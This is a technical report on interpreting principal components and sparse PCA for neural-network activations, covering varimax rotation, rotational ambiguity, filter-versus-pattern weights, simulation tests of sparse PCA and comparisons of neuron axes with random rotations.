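Regression finds a good summary of the score, but its coefficients also need careful interpretation. In the example above, neuron 2 has a negative coefficient even though its correlation with the score is +0.49. The coefficient describes what neuron 2 adds once neuron 1 is in the equation, not whether neuron 2 and the score rise together.

Simplifying the loadings is sometimes harmless. Jolliffe rounded the loadings of eight blood-chemistry variables to the nearest 0.2, and the first direction turned by only about 8 degrees. None of its eight loadings rounded to zero, so every variable stayed in the sum.

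### Component rotation and simple structure

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had a different objection to principal directions. He wanted the factors behind a set of test scores to correspond to real abilities, and he doubted that the axes of greatest variance would do so. In the 1930s and 1940s he proposed looking for other axes in the same subspace, which this report calls a component rotation. He wanted axes with what he called simple structure, in which each test depends on few factors and each pair of factors shares few tests. A plot of the loadings on two such factors shows points concentrated along the two axes, with few in between.

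Thurstone judged rotations by eye. Henry Kaiser's varimax (1958) replaced this with a formula. If bⱼₖ is the loading of neuron j on rotated component k, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ bⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σⱼ bⱼₖ² )² ].

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on component k. It is large when a few loadings are large and the rest are near zero. If the directions have length one, the second term is constant, and varimax maximises the sum of the reciprocals of the directions' participation ratios.

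A three-neuron example shows why rotation may be needed. Suppose two uncorrelated signals with variance one drive the neurons, with true loadings (2, 1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41, 2). Neuron 1 receives only the first signal, neuron 3 only the second, and neuron 2 both. The covariance matrix is

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.83 |
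| Neuron 3 | 0 | 2.83 | 4 |

Its nonzero eigenvalues are 8 and 4, and its principal directions are (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) and (0.71, 0, −0.71). The first direction is the average of the two signals and the second is their difference. Neuron 2 has the largest loading on the first direction and a loading of zero on the second, so an analyst might well conclude that neuron 2 belongs to one process and that neurons 1 and 3 each belong to two.

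To recover the truth, multiply each direction by the matching singular value of the true loading matrix, √8 = 2.83 and √4 = 2. This gives (1.41, 2, 1.41) and (1.41, 0, −1.41). A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2:

(2.83, 2, 0)/√2 = (2, 1.41, 0) and (0, 2, 2.83)/√2 = (0, 1.41, 2).

Varimax gives exactly this angle. The participation ratios of the principal directions are 2.67 and 2, while those of the true loading vectors are both 1.8. PCA can therefore hide concentration, and it can also create spurious concentration when independent neurons merely have different variances.

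Scaling is essential here, because rotating the unit-length directions by 45 degrees instead gives (0.85, 0.5, −0.15), with a spurious negative loading on neuron 3. The true loading vectors aren't perpendicular, so rotating perpendicular vectors of equal length can't produce them. Jolliffe found the same sensitivity in real data on Mediterranean sea temperatures, where one choice of scaling gave a rotated component with a clear negative area in the central Mediterranean that the other choices did not produce.

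Jolliffe lists other drawbacks of rotation. The analyst has to choose a rotation criterion, although the choice among common ones often matters little. Keeping four components instead of three can change all of the rotated ones. Rotation also spreads the variance more evenly across components, so it can obscure a dominant one.

### Can the data choose a rotation?

The main objection to component rotation is that it can't improve the fit. If L is the matrix of scaled loadings and R is a rotation, then (LR)(LR)ᵀ = LLᵀ, so the rotated loadings imply the same covariance matrix. When the signals are Gaussian, the covariance matrix contains all the information in the data about the loadings, so collecting more data can't help to choose between rotations. In the three-neuron example, varimax succeeded because the true loadings happened to contain zeros. If the true loadings had been (1.41, 2, 1.41)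 and (1.41, 0, −1.41), the covariance matrix would have been identical and varimax would have rotated the loadings away from the true ones.

The same problem affects current work on language models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the residual-stream activations of two models into up to 32,000 regions and fitted ten loading vectors in each. They note that rotating these vectors leaves the fitted model unchanged, so they treat the subspace as meaningful rather than any single vector. They still labelled individual vectors as semantic or syntactic, using the text at each extreme, and the labellers rarely chose "no pattern". A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that an axis is the right one, since different axes could have fitted equally well.

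Rohe and Zeng (2020) reply in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the objection depends on the Gaussian assumption. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that independent variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation only if they are Gaussian. If the factors are not Gaussian, the shape of the data contains information about their axes.

Fourth powers can detect that shape. Take two independent factors with variance one, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be their excess kurtosis, meaning their kurtosis minus 3. An axis at angle θ from the first factor has excess kurtosis

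κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ.

Adding the value for the perpendicular axis gives (κ₁ + κ₂)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). If both factors have heavy tails, this total is largest when the axes match the factors and falls to half that at 45 degrees. If both are Gaussian, the total is zero at every angle, and the data can't show which axes match the factors.

Rohe and Zeng state four conditions for varimax to recover the factors, up to their order and signs:

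- the observations are independent draws from one distribution
- the factors are independent of each other within each observation
- each factor has variance one, which is only a choice of units
- each factor has a kurtosis above 3

Their proof for finite, noisy data also limits how extreme the values can be, and requires the numbers of observations and variables to grow together. A factor that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time always has a kurtosis above 3, so they interpret Thurstone's search for zeros as an informal test of the fourth condition. An on-off factor that is on for a fraction r of observations has a kurtosis of 1/(r(1 − r)) − 3, so it meets the condition if it is on less than about 21 per cent or more than about 79 per cent of the time.

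Later work keeps the central assumptions. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) studies varimax when the tails are only slightly heavy or the number of factors grows, and gives conditions under which it works or fails. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) describes a method that finds the axes one at a time, but again assumes independent, heavy-tailed factors.

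These conditions concern how the factors vary over inputs, so the procedure that relies on them rotates the scores. Rotating the loadings instead requires the same conditions to hold across neurons, so each factor's loadings must behave like heavy-tailed draws, with most neurons near zero and a few far from it. This is close to assuming the concentration the analyst hopes to find. An analyst who rotates loadings until they look sparse should at least compare them with loadings from random subspaces rotated the same way.

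Heavy tails can also come from a few unusual observations. Rohe and Zeng applied their method to 300,000 *New York Times* articles and removed 12 of the first 50 components because a few articles dominated them. Neural activations are often sparse enough to pass the kurtosis test, but independence is harder to defend, since a network's features, such as those for legal language and formal tone, may well occur together.

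### Why nearly equal eigenvalues make loadings unstable

Chance correlations can mix independent neurons that have nearly equal variances, and the same happens to any principal directions with close eigenvalues. To see how far they turn, write the data in terms of two true principal directions with variances λ₁ and λ₂. Their scores are uncorrelated in the population, but a finite sample gives them a small chance covariance s. PCA removes it by turning the axes through an angle θ, where approximately

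tan 2θ = 2s / (λ₁ − λ₂).

If the scores are independent, the typical size of s is √(λ₁λ₂/n) for n independent observations. Because the gap between the variances is in the denominator, the same chance covariance causes a larger turn when the gap is small.

| Variances | Observations | Typical turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 5,000 | about 1° |
| 10 and 9 | 5,000 | about 7.5° |
| 10 and 9 | 500 | about 20° |
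| 10 and 9.9 | 5,000 | almost any angle |

Activations from successive timesteps or neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so 5,000 rows may contain only as much information as several hundred independent ones.

Rotating two principal directions within the plane they span can change which neurons look important. The directions (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) each have loadings of equal size on all four neurons. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), and the neurons now appear to form two separate pairs.

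The sum of a neuron's squared loadings over the whole group of directions doesn't change under any rotation within the subspace. Here it is 0.5 for every neuron before and after the rotation. This sum can show that a neuron takes part in the subspace, but not which single direction it belongs to.

Jolliffe suggests rotating only components with similar eigenvalues. This loses little, because when eigenvalues are close there is no good reason to prefer the original axes, and the choice of scaling hardly matters. In ratings of painters on four qualities, the eigenvalues were 2.27, 1.04, 0.40 and 0.29. Jolliffe left the first two components alone and rotated the last two, one of which became almost a pure contrast between expression and composition. The result is easier to describe, but the rotation was chosen for simplicity, so treating the new axis as a real process requires separate evidence.

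### Recovering pure spectra from mixtures

Chemists have a version of this problem in which the right answer is often physically meaningful. They shine light through mixtures and record how much each one absorbs at many wavelengths. To a good approximation, a mixture's spectrum is the sum of the spectra of its pure ingredients, weighted by their concentrations. In matrix form, X = CPᵀ, where C holds the concentrations and P the pure spectra. For any invertible matrix T,

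CPᵀ = (CT)(T⁻¹Pᵀ),

so different spectra with different concentrations fit the measurements equally well. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity, although T can stretch and shear as well as rotate.

Physical constraints rule out many of these solutions. Let the loadings of the three-neuron example be the spectra of two chemicals at three wavelengths, (2, 1.41, 0) for A and (0, 1.41, 2) for B. The second principal direction, (0.71, 0, −0.71), can't be a spectrum because absorption can't be negative. But another candidate for the spectrum of A is A's true spectrum plus t times B's:

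(2, 1.41 + 1.41t, 2t).

Non-negative absorption requires t to be at least zero. To reproduce a mixture with amounts c_A and c_B, the new solution needs c_B − t c_A of chemical B, which also can't be negative. If every mixture has at least one part of B to four parts of A, any t between 0 and 0.25 is possible. At t = 0.25, the spectrum of A appears to be (2, 1.77, 0.5), with absorption at a wavelength where A actually absorbs nothing. If one sample were pure A, t would have to be zero, and the spectrum of A would be known.

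Non-negativity therefore narrows the range of answers but often leaves more than one. ReLU activations are also non-negative, so a similar factorisation is possible before the mean is subtracted. But a process in a network can reduce a neuron's activation, so non-negative loadings are an extra assumption there, and it is less well justified than it is for absorption, where physics supports it. Residual-stream coordinates can be positive or negative, so the constraint has no natural justification for them.

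### Large weights that only cancel noise

Brain researchers often train a linear decoder to predict what a person is doing from many recording channels, and then treat the channels with the largest weights as the source of the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use a two-channel example to show why this can go wrong. The first channel records the signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s perfectly. Both channels get weights of the same size, although the second contains no signal.

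The empty channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, only the first channel's average differs between the two conditions. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output correlates at 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

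Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the channels, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The difference corresponds to that between component weights and loadings. Their formula converts a matrix of filters W into patterns A:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Σₛ that of the extracted signals. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with that signal. If s has variance 1 and d has an independent variance of 9, then the filter (1, −1) becomes the pattern (1, 0), and the empty channel correctly gets zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this conversion on magnetic recordings of brain activity for the same reason.

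Ordinary PCA passes this test because its component weights equal its loadings. They differ once the analyst scales and rotates the components. In the three-neuron example, the first signal has the pattern (2, 1.41, 0), but the component weights that extract it are (0.375, 0.177, −0.125). Neuron 3 contains none of the first signal. Its weight is negative because neuron 2 mixes both signals, and subtracting some of neuron 3's activity removes the second one.

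Converting a filter into a pattern can't correct a bad decomposition. Haufe and colleagues point out that the pattern is only as accurate as the signal the filter extracts, so converting an arbitrary principal direction returns the same arbitrary loadings.

A zero in the pattern also means something different in a network than in a brain scan. The brain doesn't use the decoder that a researcher builds for a scan, but a network's next layer may itself compute h₁ − h₂ to remove a disturbance. Neuron 2 then carries no information about the signal, but replacing its activation with its mean would leave the disturbance in the output.

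## Sparse PCA tested on data with a known answer

Sparse PCA avoids the problem of ignored small loadings by setting most coefficients to exactly zero as it computes the components. Statisticians can test whether it selects the right variables by generating data from components they chose themselves. These tests show that sparse PCA methods can fit the data well and still select the wrong variables. The same check isn't available for a trained network's activations, because nobody knows their true components.

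### Why statisticians wanted exact zeros

Thresholding, or dropping the small loadings of a finished component, requires an arbitrary cutoff and can keep the wrong variables, as it did with the French food data. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (Merola, 2021) describes a similar case with 12 ability tests taken by students. Thresholding the first component leaves three tests, although a combination of two of them is almost perfectly correlated with the full component.

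A second reason is that ordinary PCA can fail when there are many variables and few observations. Suppose that activations consist of one true direction plus equal noise in every neuron. Let c be the number of neurons divided by the number of observations, and ω the variance of the signal along the true direction divided by the noise variance of one neuron. Iain Johnstone and Arthur Lu (2009) worked out how far the estimated direction ends up from the true one in large datasets. In the form that Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021), in *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, quote, the squared cosine of the angle between them approaches

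(ω² − c) / (ω² + cω),

or zero if ω² is smaller than c.

| Neurons | Independent observations | ω | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5,000 | 10 | 6° |
| 512 | 5,000 | 1 | 26° |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 10 | 34° |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 2 | 90° |

An estimate at 90° to the true direction gives no information about it. Collecting more data doesn't help if the number of neurons grows in proportion. Sparse methods can do better because they have far fewer numbers to estimate, but only if the true direction is sparse. This problem matters more for gene expression or brain recordings than for artificial networks, where a researcher can usually make c small by running more inputs.

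### Two objectives

The best-known method is SPCA, which Hui Zou, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed in 2006. It looks for a matrix W of component weights and a matrix P of loadings that minimise

‖X − XWPᵀ‖² + λ₁ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖₁ + λ₂ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖², with PᵀP = I.

The first term is the squared error after compressing the activations into scores XW and reconstructing them with P. The second, the lasso penalty, adds up the absolute values of the component weights. It produces exact zeros because its pull toward zero doesn't weaken as a weight shrinks. The third, the ridge penalty, adds up the squared weights. It stabilises the result when neurons are highly correlated, and it allows more nonzero weights than there are observations, which the lasso alone does not. The condition PᵀP = I keeps the loading vectors at length one and at right angles to each other.

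SPCA alternates between two steps. With P fixed, it regresses each score Xpₖ on the neurons, with both penalties. With W fixed, it finds the best perpendicular loadings from a singular value decomposition of XᵀXW. The second step does nothing to produce zeros, so these loadings are generally dense.

USLPCA, which Adachi and Trendafilov published in 2016, makes the loadings sparse instead. It minimises

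‖X − ZPᵀ‖², with ZᵀZ = I and exactly k nonzero loadings per component.

The scores Z must be uncorrelated, but each can depend on every neuron. With the scores fixed, each loading comes from a separate regression of one neuron on one score, so high correlations between neurons don't make this step unstable.

In ordinary PCA these two problems have the same solution apart from scaling. To see why sparsity separates them, take a score z = Xw. The loadings that best reconstruct the neurons from it are

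p = Sw / (wᵀSw),

where S is the covariance matrix. If w is a principal direction, Sw equals λw and the formula returns w itself. Setting some entries of w to zero usually means that it is no longer an eigenvector, and then p and w differ. For example, if two neurons have variance one and a correlation of 0.8, the component weights (1, 0) give the loadings (1, 0.8). The score makes no use of neuron 2, but neuron 2 still rises and falls with it.

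A zero component weight therefore doesn't show that a neuron is uninvolved, since other neurons may already supply the same information. Nonzero weights can also be misleading when neurons are redundant. Hu and Yang (2026), in *An Interpretable and Stable Framework for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, generated four variables by adding equally strong noise to one hidden signal. SPCA correctly put all four in the same component but gave them weights of 0.39, 0.65, 0.34 and 0.56. Ranking four such neurons by weight would be meaningless, because they all carry the signal equally well.

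Sparse PCA also has the scale problem. If a ReLU neuron's activation becomes ten times larger, a component weight one-tenth the size makes the same contribution to the score, with one-tenth of the lasso penalty. Rescaling a neuron can therefore lower the penalty for selecting it without changing what the network computes.

### Finding the zeros

The most direct test of these two methods is in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* by Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023). They first apply both methods to the three-neuron example used earlier for component rotation, written as a noise-free matrix of five observations, and require one zero per component. Both methods can get stuck in a solution that no small change improves, so they run each method from the ordinary principal directions, which is the usual practice, and also from 100 random points, keeping the solution with the lowest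 loss.

| Method | Start | Sparse coefficients, component 1 | Sparse coefficients, component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPCA (component weights) | PCA | (0, 1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |
| SPCA (component weights) | Random | (0.83, 0.56, 0) | (0, 0.02, 1.14) |
| USLPCA (loadings) | PCA | (1.85, 1.85, 0) | (0.77, 0, −1.85) |
| USLPCA (loadings) | Random | (2, 1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41, 2) |

Only the last row matches the true loadings. When SPCA starts from PCA, it builds its first component from neuron 2 alone, yet the scores are identical to those of ordinary PCA. This happens because neuron 2 always equals the sum of the other two divided by √2, so the weights (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) and (0, 1.41, 0) give the same score on every observation. With random starts, SPCA finds a better solution to its own optimization problem, but neuron 2 has almost no part in the second component. When USLPCA starts from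 PCA, it fails because it stops at a solution that explains 90 per cent of the variance, when 100 per cent is possible.

The main simulation generates data in three ways:

- from sparse singular vectors, where component weights and loadings are sparse together
- from sparse loadings
- from sparse component weights with dense loadings

Park and colleagues crossed these with 50 or 500 variables, 50 or 90 per cent zeros, and 0, 10 or 50 per cent noise, which gave 36 conditions. Each condition had 50 datasets, 1,800 in all, with 100 observations and two components per dataset. They analysed every dataset with both methods and both ways of starting. The second way this time used 20 starts, one from PCA and 19 random. They also gave both methods the true number of zeros, which an analyst of real data wouldn't know.

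For noise-free data generated from sparse singular vectors or sparse loadings, all four analyses correctly identified every zero and nonzero coefficient. For data generated from sparse component weights, recovery was poor even without noise. USLPCA generally identified zeros better than SPCA, including on data generated from SPCA's model. Multiple starts helped, most of all for sparse component weights.

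The recovery rate is the share of coefficients that a method correctly labels as zero or nonzero, and it has to be compared with chance. If 90 per cent of the coefficients are zero, a method that places the right number of zeros at random will label 82 per cent of them correctly on average (0.9² + 0.1²). If 50 per cent are zero, it will label half correctly. A recovery rate of 85 per cent could therefore be barely better than chance in one condition and much better in another.

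The scores were much easier to recover than the zeros. Even when the component weights were sparse, the median similarity between true and estimated scores was mostly above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. This is probably because very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same scores, as in the three-neuron example. The choice of starting point affected which coefficients were zero but made no visible difference to the variance explained. Accurate scores and a good fit are therefore weak evidence that a method has selected the right neurons.

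The same thing happened with real data. Park and colleagues ran SPCA on 1,107 measurements of gene activity in 27 people, with three components of 107 nonzero weights each. SPCA explained 36.6 per cent of the variance whether it started from the PCA solution or used multiple starts, but only 28.3 per cent of the nonzero weights found with multiple starts also appeared in the solution started from PCA. A single run would not have shown that another, equally good fit selected mostly different genes. By contrast, on a personality questionnaire with 24 items written for each of five traits, both SPCA runs selected the same items, and most items in each component belonged to one trait.

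### Exploring or summarising

Guerra-Urzola and colleagues tested more methods under a similar design. Three make loadings sparse: thresholding after varimax, thresholding after a related rotation called simplimax, and sPCA-rSVD, which penalises the loadings directly. The other three, SPCA, pathSPCA and GPower, make component weights sparse. The researchers again used three generating models, with 108 conditions per model and 100 datasets per condition. The datasets had 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, and the researchers again gave the methods the true number of zeros.

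They measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients and scores, the share of true zeros that a method missed, and the variance explained. When the data and the method had sparsity in different places, they also measured the cosine similarity between true and estimated quantities. If 80 per cent of the true coefficients and 80 per cent of the estimated ones are zero, at least three-quarters of the true zeros must coincide with estimated ones, so even the worst possible method misses only 25 per cent of them, and pathSPCA came close to that.

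When the method matched the data, sPCA-rSVD and thresholded varimax both recovered sparse loadings reasonably well, and sPCA-rSVD missed the fewest zeros. This gives thresholding some support, at least when it follows a rotation and the correct number of zeros is known. GPower was the best of the methods for component weights. More variables helped varimax and sPCA-rSVD but hurt SPCA and GPower, which have to solve a regression with all the variables at once. When weights and loadings were both sparse, SPCA's coefficients became much worse with 100 or 1,000 variables, but it still explained about 80 per cent of the variance, the correct amount.

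Guerra-Urzola and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, recommend sparse loadings for exploring the structure of data and sparse component weights for summarising it. An earlier comparison, *A flexible framework for sparse simultaneous component based data integration*, gives a reason for this: sparse loadings stay close to the correlations between variables and components, while sparse weights reconstruct the data better. Sparse loadings are therefore the better starting point for finding which neurons take part in a pattern of activity. Sparse weights are more useful for finding a few neurons that are enough to monitor the pattern.

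### Overlapping components

SPCA does not always recover the true loadings from noise-free data. It missed them in the three-neuron example, where the two components overlap because both involve neuron 2. Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of overlap in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I*, using artificial chemical spectra with 20 wavelengths. When one ingredient absorbed at wavelengths 1 to 10 and the other at 11 to 20, ordinary PCA and every sparse method recovered both spectra perfectly. When three ingredients absorbed at wavelengths 1 to 10, 6 to 15 and 11 to 20, no method recovered all three spectra, although the data contained no noise and followed a sparse model exactly.

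Overlap is probably the normal case in a network, where a neuron may respond to several features. It also creates a problem of accounting, because overlapping components can both take credit for the same variance. In the three-ingredient example, the usual calculation, which takes the sum of the squared scores as the explained variance, gave SPCA explained and unexplained variance that added up to 1.77 times the variance in the data. Camacho and colleagues correct this by computing all the scores together,

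Z = XP(PᵀP)⁻¹,

where P now holds the sparse coefficients, and measuring the variance of the reconstruction ZPᵀ. The total then comes to exactly 1. They also show that the adjustment for correlated scores that Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani had suggested is generally wrong.

Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2021), in *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part II*, examine methods that extract components one at a time. These methods find a component, subtract it from the data and search what is left, a procedure called deflation. In ordinary PCA this is harmless. But suppose that two independent signals a and b drive three neurons, whose activations are a, a + b and b. The true sparse directions are (0.71, 0.71, 0) for a and (0, 0.71, 0.71) for b. Even if the method finds the first direction exactly, its score is 0.71 × (2a + b), which includes some of b. Subtracting the component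 leaves

−½b, ½b and b.

Neuron 1 now appears to carry signal b, which it never received. An analyst interpreting the second component could easily assign neuron 1 to the wrong process.

With the three overlapping spectra, one widely used deflation method recovered the three loading vectors with accuracies of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect. SPCA, which fits all its components together, reached 0.98, 0.92 and 0.95, but left 4.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.0 per cent for the deflation method. Camacho and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 random datasets with 200 variables and five components, so choosing a sparse model by its fit can favour the less accurate one. When they applied the deflation method to real measurements of 23 mixtures of five known chemicals, two components roughly matched pure chemicals and the other three matched poorly or not at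 all.

Camacho, Smilde and colleagues (2025) conclude in *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part III* that SPCA was the best algorithm in their series. They give new derivations of its equations, and of how to compute and interpret its parameters, because they think users have understood its constraints poorly. Their ranking can be consistent with SPCA's weak results in the other simulations, because the series mostly compares SPCA with deflation methods, on noise-free data with overlapping components, and does not include USLPCA. SPCA can avoid the errors of deflation and still be worse than a sparse-loading method at identifying which loadings are zero.

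*Unifying Weights and Loadings in Sparse Component Analysis* (Chaniyara and Van Deun, 2026) proposes a method that removes the ambiguity by forcing component weights and loadings to be equal, which leaves only one set of coefficients to interpret. The method also fixes the number of nonzero coefficients. They report stable selection of variables and well-defined scores. However, equality is an assumption about the data, and it fails in the three-neuron example. Neuron 3 has a loading of zero on the first signal but a negative component weight for extracting it, so no single vector can represent both the loadings and the weights, even after rescaling.

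### Sparse components in rotated activations

All of these tests assume that the variables are the right axes in which to look for sparsity. That is reasonable for questionnaire items, but for neurons it needs evidence. Running sparse PCA can't supply that evidence, because an analyst who asks for five nonzero loadings per component will get five, whatever the data look like.

Rotating the activations from X to XQ, where Q is a rotation matrix, and replacing W and P with QᵀW and QᵀP leaves the squared error and the ridge penalty unchanged. Only the lasso penalty, or the count of nonzero coefficients, changes. For example, the vector (1, 0) has one nonzero entry and a lasso penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero entries and a penalty of 1.41. Sparse PCA will then return a different vector that is sparse in the new axes, even if those axes are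 random mixtures of neurons.

What can differ is how much variance the sparse components explain. This suggests a control:

1. Centre the activations, and standardise them if the analysis requires it.
2. Multiply them by a random rotation, without standardising again afterwards.
3. Run the same sparse method on both versions, with the same number of components, nonzero coefficients and starting points.
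4. Compare the variance explained, preferably on new inputs, and repeat with many random rotations.

Ordinary PCA explains the same variance in both versions, so a difference at equal sparsity must come from the axes. A bad starting point also affects this comparison less than it affects a list of selected neurons, since the choice of start barely changed explained variance in simulations by Park and colleagues.

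Suppose a layer of 512 neurons has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along every perpendicular direction, for a total variance of 611, and five neurons share the strong direction equally. After a random rotation, the five largest entries of that direction hold only about 8 per cent of its squared length, so the best component that uses only five coordinates has a variance of about 1 + 99 × 0.08 = 8.9.

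| Method | Variance explained, original neurons | Variance explained, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA, one component | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Five nonzero loadings | 16.4% | 1.5% |
| Five nonzero component weights, dense loadings | 16.4% | 14.7% |

The control works well for sparse loadings but almost fails for sparse component weights. A strong signal spread over 512 coordinates can be estimated fairly accurately from any five that carry a reasonable amount of it, and dense loadings then use that estimate to reconstruct all the others. SPCA could therefore explain nearly as much variance in random axes as in the true ones. The formula of Camacho and colleagues reconstructs the activations from the sparse coefficients alone. It restores the difference between true and random axes, giving an explained variance of 1.5 per cent in the rotated data.

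With several components, the analyst also has to decide how to keep them distinct. *msPCA* (2026), a software paper, points out that sparse components, unlike ordinary ones, generally can't have both perpendicular directions and uncorrelated scores. The analyst should apply the same constraint to both versions of the data. *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA* (2026) adds that cumulative variance is not a well-defined guide to the number of sparse components, so it is safer to fix that number in advance.

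A large difference would show that the neuron axes describe the covariance more compactly than random axes. It wouldn't show that the selected neurons work together, because unequal variances can also produce a difference. In the example, each of the five neurons has a variance of 20.8, and every other neuron has a variance of 1. If the analyst first shuffles each neuron's activations, as in the earlier control for unequal variances, a component with five nonzero loadings explains 3.4 per cent of the variance in the original axes and about half a per cent after rotation. Most of the original 16.4 per cent therefore came from shared activity, but even without shared activity, the component explains about seven times as much variance in the original axes as in the rotated ones.

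The control can also miss axes that matter. If 512 neurons represent 512 unrelated features with equal variance, their covariance matrix is the same after any rotation, so no covariance-based method can detect a difference. If one signal drives all 512 neurons equally, the rotated data will look sparser than the original, because any five neurons account for only 1 per cent of the direction's squared length before rotation, while the five largest coordinates account for about 8 per cent after it.

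## Trained networks and brains compared with rotated versions

Covariance can look the same in every set of axes even when the neuron axes matter, so researchers have also compared neurons with rotated axes by counting how many axes respond to a recognisable concept, checking whether separately trained networks learn similar axes, and measuring where activations cluster. Neurons usually do better than random directions in these tests, but well-chosen directions often do better than neurons.

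### Why an activation function makes the neuron axes special

Elhage and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an activation function makes a layer's axes special because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose a layer receives two signals, a and b, which are (1, 3) on one input and (2, 2) on another. If neuron 1 receives a and neuron 2 receives b, ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged. Rotating the signals by 45 degrees before ReLU gives neuron 1 (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 (a − b)/√2. The first pair becomes (2.83, −1.41) and the second becomes (2.83, 0). ReLU turns −1.41 into zero, so both inputs produce the activations (2.83, 0), and no later layer can distinguish them.

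The signals each neuron receives therefore affect what the network can compute, and aligning signals with individual neurons can reduce the training error. This depends on ReLU switching neurons off on some inputs. If all the neurons stay positive on every input, both before and after the rotation, ReLU changes nothing and the next layer can undo the rotation.

Elhage and colleagues also describe an opposing pressure, which they call superposition. A network may represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, by giving the features directions that are not quite perpendicular. One of their small models has to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features are usually present, the model represents only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it represents four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90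 per cent it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. The model applies no activation function to these two dimensions, so their axes aren't special. But no network can give each of five features its own neuron if it has only two neurons.

An activation function thus makes features more likely to align with neurons, but having too few neurons can prevent this. Even in a layer with special axes, a feature or a principal direction may be spread over many neurons.

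### Concepts in neurons and in random directions

In an early test, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons in the upper layers of image classifiers with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layers (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). The images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as clearly as those for a single neuron. They concluded that individual neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons.

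Szegedy and colleagues judged the themes by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, instead counted the concepts that each layer's neurons detected. They used images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Each neuron in a convolutional layer is a filter that the network applies across the image, so its activations form a map. Bau and colleagues kept only the places where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. For each concept, they divided the area where those places overlapped the concept by the total area that either covered. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

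They applied this to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Randomly rotating the activations of the layer's 256 neurons reduced the number of different concepts by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

Both findings can be correct, as a hypothetical layer of 100 neurons shows. Each neuron detects a different concept perfectly. Each is active in 0.5 per cent of places, always at the same strength, and no two are ever active in the same place. Along a random direction, the top 0.5 per cent of places are exactly those where the neuron with the largest positive coefficient is active, so every random direction looks like a perfect detector of one neuron's concept. But some of the 100 rotated axes will have the same top neuron, so only about 63 of the 100 concepts will appear. The number of distinct concepts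 would fall by about 37 per cent, although each axis looked perfectly meaningful by itself. The drop in AlexNet was more than twice as large, so its rotated axes probably blended concepts too, as one would expect when many neurons are active at once.

The count also depends on the list of concepts. A neuron that consistently detects something not on the list is not counted. Among the 194 neurons of this layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

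The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network classifies images exactly as before, even with 80 per cent fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are separate properties. Because the rotation leaves classification unchanged, their test can show that neuron axes are unusual but can't identify the neurons on which a classification depends.

### Retraining a network after a rotation

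The rotation in *Network Dissection* came after the activation function. Brown and colleagues instead rotated a layer before it, so that the activation function acted along different axes from the original ones. They started with a small convolutional network that classified photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with 92 per cent accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to each later layer in turn.

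Even after retraining, accuracy was considerably lower, and it fell further as the rotations reached later layers. The drop was about as large as when Brown and colleagues left the same layers untrained. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, especially if that layer was deep in the network.

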